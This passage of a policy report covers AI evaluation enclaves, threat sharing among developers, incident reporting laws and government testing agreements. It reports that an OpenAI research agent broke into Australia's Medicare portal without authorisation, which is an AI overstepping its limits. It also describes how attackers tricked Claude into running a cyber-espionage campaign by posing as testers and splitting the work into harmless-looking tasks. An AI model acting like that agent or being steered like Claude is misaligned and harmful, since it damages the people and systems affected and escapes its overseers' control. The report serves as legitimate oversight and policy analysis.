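3. The developer uploads the weights and the tester uploads the questions, both in encrypted form.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

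If the code itself contains trade secrets, each side can hide parts of it, while another program confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. None of those operations can send data out of the enclave.

Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind evaluations on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first such test of a proprietary frontier-class model. The evaluation institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused questions from MLCommons, an organisation that produces AI benchmarks. The questions covered weapons and cyberattacks, among other subjects, and AVERI's staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

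The software came from OpenMined, a non-profit that had tried the idea with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. That trial used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The model was GPT-2, and the test had only five rows of data. The model and the data were both public, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports, so neither side risked exposing a secret.

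The 2026 pilot involved real secrets but still required trust. An enclave should keep data private unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. In the pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud service and verified the signed fingerprint. Some of Google's code also stayed hidden without passing the approved-list check, because rewriting it would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would make the next test more convincing.

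It is also unclear how well the method works for the largest models. Flash Lite ran on a single chip, and Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of enclaves below 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review were bigger obstacles. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* had said that the technique needed to become much more efficient before it would suit frontier models. Both claims can be right, because the largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues have not yet tried the method on such a setup.

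Enclaves already run in consumer products. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems in one such system, eight of them severe, and their fixes. In one case, the system loaded some of its settings after taking the fingerprint, so a dishonest employee could have changed how it worked without changing the fingerprint. A mistake like this could leak the questions in an AI test even if the encryption were sound.

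CAISI's work with OpenMined is at an earlier stage. The two organizations signed a research agreement in March 2026 to study tests in which the data, model or questions must stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). NIST gives national security as one reason for this confidentiality. But its examples of what the research might help measure are effects on the workforce and productivity, so a working system for weapons tests may not come soon.

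Such a system could help NNSA, which relied on synthetic prompts because it could not show Anthropic its classified material. With an enclave in a government facility, NNSA could in principle ask a model its real questions without receiving the weights. Anthropic would learn less from the test, because it could not see which questions had produced dangerous answers and would have to rely on NNSA's description of any problems to fix them.

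Hiding the questions also prevents the developer from seeing whether a dishonest tester is using an unprotected model to plan an attack. The developer would then need to vet testers more carefully and limit how much of the model's output can leave the enclave.

### Why more partners can mean more risk

Each partner may catch something the others missed, but each is also another place where secrets can leak or a model can get out. Suppose each tester independently has a 50% chance of finding a particular weakness and a 2% chance of causing a serious accident. Four testers would have a 94% chance of finding the weakness and an 8% chance of causing at least one accident. With ten testers, the chance of finding it would rise only to 99.9%, while the chance of an accident would rise to 18%.

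Real testers' methods overlap, so the benefit of adding another tester may shrink even faster, unless the new tester knows a different subject. A biology specialist and a nuclear agency are worth having even if a developer already employs several hacking experts.

Hiring fewer contractors also has a drawback, because a contractor that works for many developers can repeat the same mistake with each, although it can also learn from all of them. Irregular's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and government agencies, according to CTech. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by Irregular, notes that the company's chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on protecting weights. That expertise did not prevent the accidents in Irregular's tests, which required different precautions.

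If the weights stay on the developer's own servers, testers cannot lose them, but testers can still let an agent escape by connecting it to tools on a badly isolated network. The developer should therefore inspect that network before the first run.

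## Sharing information about threats and incidents

The news about Hugging Face led Anthropic to find similar accidents in its own tests. A warning about misuse can work the same way, with one company describing what happened to it and another checking its own records for the same thing.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often treat information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains how they differ:

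| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, usually before any harm | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Keeping the authority informed | Containing the damage and repairing it |
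| Participants | Companies, researchers, governments | Companies and regulators | The company's own teams and the people affected |

Sharing information is normally voluntary, whereas a law or an agreement usually requires reporting. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer shares information if it warns others. If someone uses the jailbreak to start an outbreak, the developer has an incident to report, and it responds by banning that person's account and blocking the jailbreak.

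The Forum wants companies to share information about near misses voluntarily. If telling a rival about a failed attack also required a company to report itself to a regulator, the company might not share the information. The Forum's members are subject to reporting laws, so they benefit from narrow definitions of reportable incidents and long deadlines. But regulators also have reason to want a narrow definition, because they could easily miss a serious report among thousands of trivial ones.

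### Why companies pool what they know

Someone whom Anthropic bans can open an account with OpenAI the same day, and unless Anthropic warns OpenAI, OpenAI would have to detect them on its own. An attacker who splits a project between two companies may never raise suspicion at either.

Suppose an attacker tries six companies in turn, and each has an independent 20% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. A company that catches the attacker protects only itself unless it shares what it found. If it does, all six can cut off the attacker, provided the other five can recognise the same person under a new name.

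Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. If each of six companies wrongly flags 1 honest user in 10,000 and they all act on each other's flags, an honest user with an account at every company has about a 6 in 10,000 chance of losing all six accounts. A company that receives a warning should therefore investigate before banning anyone.

Companies can avoid part of this problem by sharing attackers' methods instead of their identities. A description of a jailbreak helps another developer repair its safeguards, and the repair also works against attackers nobody has identified yet.

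### The Forum's agreement of March 2025

On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all of the Forum's members had signed an agreement to share safety information. By May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks or tampered training data.
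- **Threats:** attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who may be behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The definition of a threat may not cover a scientist who uses an ordinary account to ask plain questions about a pathogen, since the scientist is neither breaking into the model nor manipulating it. The Forum's public descriptions don't make clear whether companies can warn each other about such a person.

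A company that receives information may use it for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. For example, it could test its own classifier against a jailbreak shared by a rival, but could not use the jailbreak in an advertisement comparing the two products.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under their information-sharing agreement. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes. In May, the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete security improvements at member companies.

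Outsiders cannot check any of this. The Forum does not say how many warnings were shared, which companies contributed or what any particular repair involved. It could have written the same report if one of the six companies had supplied almost everything. The Forum could publish how many warnings its members sent, how long they took to arrive and how many led to a repair, without helping attackers. An example of one company's warning exposing a dangerous user at another would be even more convincing, but neither report contains one.

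The agreement also leaves out some important developers, including xAI and every Chinese company. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member frontier companies. Sharing would achieve less with developers of downloadable models, because bans have little effect when a model can be downloaded.

### Obstacles to sharing

Competition law limits what rivals can agree on, and companies discussing new abilities could easily end up discussing prices or release dates. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers and other experts to define what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. The narrow scope makes it safer to discuss a jailbreak, but it probably would not cover an agreement between rivals to delay a dangerous model, which looks more like restricting supply.

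Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A list of failed attacks, for example, can show a rival how a classifier works. The Forum keeps exchanges confidential and restricts how members use what they learn, but engineers cannot forget a rival's idea once they have learned it. Companies may therefore be more willing to share attacks than defences.

The Forum's announcements mention intellectual property and competition law but not users' privacy. A company can protect privacy by sharing the attacker's technique, an internet address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file without sharing the conversations. In its work with NNSA, Anthropic solved a similar problem by testing its nuclear classifier on synthetic prompts. Withholding conversations is harder in biology, where they may be the only evidence that something is wrong.

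A working jailbreak is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Forum members therefore share jailbreaks through a closed channel, which the Forum also intends to use for other tools too sensitive to publish.

The last obstacle is liability, since a regulator or a victim's lawyer could use a company's admission of a weakness as evidence against it. The Frontier Model Forum told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, which should reassure members that their private warnings will not become official reports.

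In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from certain lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack, as long as they first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. But as of July 2026, Congress had authorised the Act's main protections only until 30 September, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The Act concerns cybersecurity, so it would probably not protect a company that warned others about someone trying to make a biological weapon.

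### The US clearinghouse for software flaws

The US government has set up a channel for the software flaws that AI finds. Section 2(d) of President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The secretary had to consult the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which is separate from CAISI), among others. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

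The clearinghouse is meant to handle a large number of reports. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained that the project's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, now receives about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026).

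The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It collects reports of software flaws, removes duplicates, checks that the flaws are real and ranks them by urgency. It then sends some of them to VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's platform, where the people who found a flaw and the company that makes the software can arrange a repair before anyone publishes the details. VINCE has operated since 2020, so only the steps before it are new.

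Gold Eagle appears to be operating, but there is little public evidence of what it has achieved. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws. The White House gave no figures and declined to name the companies involved, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). It also had not said how sensitive data would be protected or which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, according to *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026).

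Later descriptions of Gold Eagle answer some of these questions. The law firm McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* notes that the system was not open to the public. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* names the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers, but treats confidentiality and liability as open issues for companies considering joining. Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* reports that experts thought the government had promised too much, but believed Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first.

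Senator Mark Warner argued that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that Trump's AI order balanced innovation and safety well (FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)). Voluntary participation may be enough for banks, which want other people's software fixed, but it is less likely to work for a company that would have to reveal an embarrassing flaw in its own product.

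Even with full participation, someone has to fix the flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of the flaws found through Project Glasswing. Of the 5,276 counted as real and unique in early November, only 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Another 4,866 were waiting with the software's maintainers.

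Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used cURL project, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had checked by early November, 19 were not security flaws. Gold Eagle will help maintainers like him if it filters out such reports instead of adding to their work by passing on more.

Gold Eagle also covers only software flaws, so it has no role in warning one AI developer that another has just banned a dangerous user.

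### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The damage Anthropic described was far from catastrophic.

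The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The attackers mostly used ordinary security tools, which revealed little, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. At the peak of that activity, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several a second.

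Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the campaign reached, banning accounts as it found them. It notified victims where it thought this appropriate, told authorities and industry partners, and improved its classifiers. It published its account on 13 November, about two months after detecting the group.

The bans were incident response, contacting the authorities was incident reporting, and notifying industry partners was information sharing. Anthropic did not name the authorities or say when it sent the notices, so outsiders cannot tell how long a victim waited to learn of a break-in.

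Anthropic detected the group without a tip from another company, but it could see only what the group did with Claude. If the group also used another company's model, or switched to one after the bans, only that company could have noticed. Anthropic does not say whether its partners searched their own records or found anything.

Publication reached many more defenders than a private warning could have. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack methods, added an entry on the campaign that any security team can use. But publication can also spread mistakes. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day. The company has continued to publish such reports, and its September 2026 report has labels for 37 groups or campaigns.

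### The agent in Australia's Medicare portal

A 2026 accident caused by an AI agent shows how slowly a warning can travel. A company that discovered a terrorist using its model to attack a hospital would have to warn a government in much the same way.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data elsewhere, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the government later gave to parliament:

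- **18 June:** The agent enters the portal. In Australia it is already 19 June.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff see the email during a daily check of the inbox.
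- **15 September:** The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber intelligence, and takes the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in.

The notice came 84 days after 18 June, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time. OpenAI took 55 days to find and record the break-in and another 29 to tell the agency.

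OpenAI said that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agency rated the impact as low.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026)). The eventual email had only five paragraphs, so OpenAI could probably have sent something like it in August. The agency needed to know only which portal had the flaw and how the agent had got in. While OpenAI investigated, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it.

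The Australian side also lost time. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency took five days to confirm the flaw and switch off the portal. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up that year, heard about the incident four days later. Governments could avoid some of this delay by giving developers an emergency contact available at any hour.

Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything until both sides agreed. A short delay is reasonable while a flaw is unfixed. But if the affected government can block publication indefinitely, it can also hide its own mistakes, so the two sides should agree on when the delay will end.

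### What the reporting rules would have required

California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (as amended in 2026), and the EU's Code of Practice (published in July 2025) set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| Rules | In effect from | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in the 24-hour case |
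| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A New York state office |
| EU Code | August 2025, for companies that signed | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it, although the short deadlines in New York and the EU look strict. Under SB 53, a developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also report deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or loss of control of a model, and any case where a model deceives the developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.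 New York's amended definition is similar.

Neither state's law would have required a report on GTG-1002. The laws were not yet in effect in September 2025, and Anthropic described no deaths, injuries or damage on the scale that would require a report. Nor did the model deceive Anthropic, though the attackers deceived the model.

The EU Code is broader because it counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. If GTG-1002's intrusions qualified, Anthropic's first report was due five days after it learned that Claude was involved, about halfway through its ten-day investigation. That may depend on how serious the intrusions were and whether any victims were in the EU. Anthropic says it coordinated with authorities, which may have included the AI Office. The Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026.

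SB 53 was in effect when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because nobody was hurt, the damage was slight, and the published facts do not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. Under the EU Code, OpenAI could have argued that the break-in had too little impact to count as a serious breach.

If all three sets of rules had applied and OpenAI had discovered the break-in on 12 August, its first report would have been due on 15 August in New York, 17 August in the EU and 27 August in California. Each date is at least two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But none of the rules would have shortened the 55 days before 12 August, because their deadlines run from discovery. A company that rarely reviews its records can therefore stay within the law for months without knowing what its models have done.

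The reports would also have gone to officials in Albany, Brussels and Sacramento, not to the Australian agency that could switch off the portal. A developer may comply with all three jurisdictions' reporting rules and still not tell the victim. Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027, which could require developers to notify the affected organisation directly.

The Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the authority expects a full analysis of the cause. The EU Code addresses this with a brief first report, regular updates and a final report after the company has resolved the incident. Under a similar rule in Australia, OpenAI could have named the portal and the flaw in August and explained the agent's behaviour later.

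## What government testing agreements commit each side to

Testing agreements let officials look for dangers before a developer releases a model, whereas incident reports reach a government after something has gone wrong. CAISI has such agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2026 President Trump added a separate voluntary scheme that covers only hacking ability.

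### What is public about CAISI's agreements

CAISI described the agreements in a short announcement on 5 May 2026. Under them, its staff can evaluate a model before and after release and do related research with the company. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

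This shows outsiders what the two sides can do, but little of what they must do. The word "frequently", for example, describes a usual practice without requiring it. The announcement does not include the text of the agreements or the terms that would matter most in a disagreement: how long before release a company must hand over its model, whether it has to wait for the results, and whether CAISI may publish them.

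CAISI's total of more than 40 completed evaluations is also hard to interpret, because CAISI did not say how many dangers it found or what the companies changed. It has evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download. If those evaluations count towards the 40, some of the total was not done under the agreements.

The older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were no more open. They gave the government access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

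Companies still benefit from signing because they get testers with security clearances and can tell customers that someone else has examined the model. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, called rigorous testing essential to building trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In section 3, he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence agency) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a test of AI models' hacking ability and a framework for examining the strongest models before release. The text published by the White House has these main clauses:

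| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | A classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities, and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials | The threshold, and when officials will share results with developers |
| 3(b)(i) | Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies | What happens if a developer does not ask |
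| 3(b)(ii) | Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners" | Any minimum period |
| 3(b)(iii) | Developers and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access | The criteria for selection |
| 3(c) | Nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model | Powers that agencies have under other laws |

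The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, because the benchmark is classified. The public also had no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually gets one when a federal agency sets a standard.

The 30 days end when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Officials earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the maximum just covers the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside testing. But a developer that gave the government only a week would still comply with the order.

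Trusted partners are supposed to help protect critical infrastructure. In another section of the order, Trump told CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. That could help a small water company that no developer would choose as a partner.

Section 3 concerns cyber risk, not biological risk. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers, so its agreements matter more for biological misuse than the newer, better-known framework does.

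### When the developer wants to release anyway

If CAISI finds that a model would help a novice attack a power grid and the developer still wants to release it, CAISI can explain the danger and try to persuade the company under the terms it has described. Its announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no power to delay a release, and the June order adds no such power. Amodei's proposal of 30 November would let regulators block a release.

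The government can still use other laws. Clause 3(c) limits only section 3 of the order, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already had. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained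 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted because of a jailbreak that came from a company, not from a government test. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, identifies the company as Amazon, which said it had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and reached abilities like those of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

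The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5* reports that officials first urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and that Amodei asked for more time and information. The account appears on a little-known website and relies on unnamed officials, so it needs confirmation. If it is right, this was a real case of a government seeing a danger, a developer declining to act at once, and the government resorting to export law.

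On 26 June the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers got both models back the next day. By then Anthropic had new safeguards for Fable 5. CAISI's researchers tested them and called them "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models.

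The government can therefore cut off access to a model within hours, but export controls are a clumsy way to do it. They apply to foreigners, so an American planning an attack could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality. Ghaffary and Eastland also report doubts about whether export law can regulate access to AI models.

Export controls also involve few checks on the government's judgement. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter had given no specific details of the national security concern. Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later told a congressional hearing that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping a review saves time when the danger is real but makes a mistake more likely.

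The government can also delay or limit a release without a formal order. That same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

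### What the EU and the UK can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company does not comply, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

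The Commission does not approve general-purpose models in advance, so a company can release one and dispute any objections afterward. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but this does not stop an attacker from using it elsewhere or remove copies people have already downloaded. The main advantage of the European approach over the American one is that companies can read the grounds for action and the possible penalties beforehand.

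UK AISI works by agreement with developers and has no power to stop a release. Microsoft has signed similar agreements with the institute and with CAISI. UK AISI can advise a company privately, and it can publish its findings, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview. Publication is one of the few ways a tester without legal powers can put pressure on a developer. It doesn't compel the company to do anything, but it can lead customers, investors and ministers to ask why the company is going ahead with a release.

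### CAISI's political position

CAISI may have lost this leverage in June. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the new order.

Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about this on 26 June. In the letter, which his office published as *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked them to let CAISI continue its work and publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned businesses in its reports about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd cited the Journal's article, so his letter does not independently confirm the instruction, but it shows that a senator from the president's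 own party found the report credible enough to object.

Trump's order had already put other agencies in charge of cyber testing. The NSA director decides which models are covered, while the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies consult. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites reports that some officials wanted national security bodies to take the lead. That is reasonable for cyber testing, because the NSA has more experience with hacking than almost anyone. But the NSA is also a spy agency, and Ropes & Gray notes that foreign developers may hesitate to give it their models.

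CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing. A draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), contains a section on CAISI, but Congress had not passed a law giving it that standing when CAISI announced its new agreements in May. Until Congress does, an administration can change CAISI's name, priorities or leadership without asking Congress.

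Officials pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days as CAISI's director, and Chris Fall replaced him. Tom's Hardware relays a Washington Post report that the White House was worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. A tester should not have a stake in the companies it examines, but a ban on past ties would leave CAISI with few qualified candidates, because people who understand frontier models have often worked for a frontier developer.

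### The dispute with Anthropic

The concern about Burns was part of a larger dispute. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Anthropic sued, so it was in court against one part of the government while giving another part access to its unreleased models.

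This makes the June export controls harder to judge. A company fighting the government may reasonably fear that officials will use a test result against it for reasons other than safety. The government's actions fit a genuine safety concern better, since officials restored access after Anthropic improved its safeguards and also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But outsiders have not seen the evidence officials relied on, so they cannot rule out that the quarrel influenced how harshly the government acted.

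Under the testing agreements, CAISI depends on companies to volunteer models without safeguards and to explain their weaknesses. A developer that suspects, even wrongly, that the government will use this information against it may share less, and CAISI's tests would then miss more.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House presented the framework to leading AI companies, including Meta and Nvidia, and the companies present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

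The White House said it did not plan to publish the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would see the details. A smaller developer could therefore build a model that the framework covers without knowing the rules.

The secrecy may also have hidden gaps in the framework. In September, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it was still unclear how a company should contact the government, who would review the models and what counted as a covered model. One source said the definition was like the government telling companies that they know when they are making a frontier model. The White House said it was still working with industry on implementation.

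Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's main argument, that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their models and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. This is a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June, though it goes further than the text of the order, which gives nobody a veto.

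The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of them:

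- The framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority.
- 28 messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared to use a model before release.

The first message is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners while still writing the rules. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the office. Joint selection therefore seems to mean that a developer proposes its customers and the government approves them. If so, an organisation that is not already a customer may be unable to become a partner.

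As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may withhold the records.

### Arguments for secrecy and voluntary terms

The White House argues that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. If it uses attack methods that defenders do not know about, publishing it would reveal those methods to criminals. Developers who saw the questions might also train a model on them or adjust it to score just below the threshold. The names of trusted partners are also sensitive, because a spy who had them would know whose accounts to steal.

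But these reasons don't apply to the scheme's basic rules. The government could explain how to apply, how long a review lasts and what happens in a disagreement without revealing any test questions. The EU's Code of Practice covers similar matters in public. The government still claims it can't release any part of the seven-page framework. It may have a reason outsiders can't see, but the spokesperson quoted by TechRadar defended keeping even unclassified material from the public.

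The case for voluntary terms is stronger. Five large developers agreed to testing without waiting for Congress to pass a law. CAISI says it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI, which is harder with legislation. A law that relied on a particular test could soon become outdated, just as UK AISI's Zero Energy test did after models solved it. A company may also be more willing to reveal a weakness to a tester that cannot punish it.

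The main problem is that a developer can withdraw when it has the most to hide. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or reviews are too short. It also notes that hackers may target the federal systems holding sensitive details about the models.

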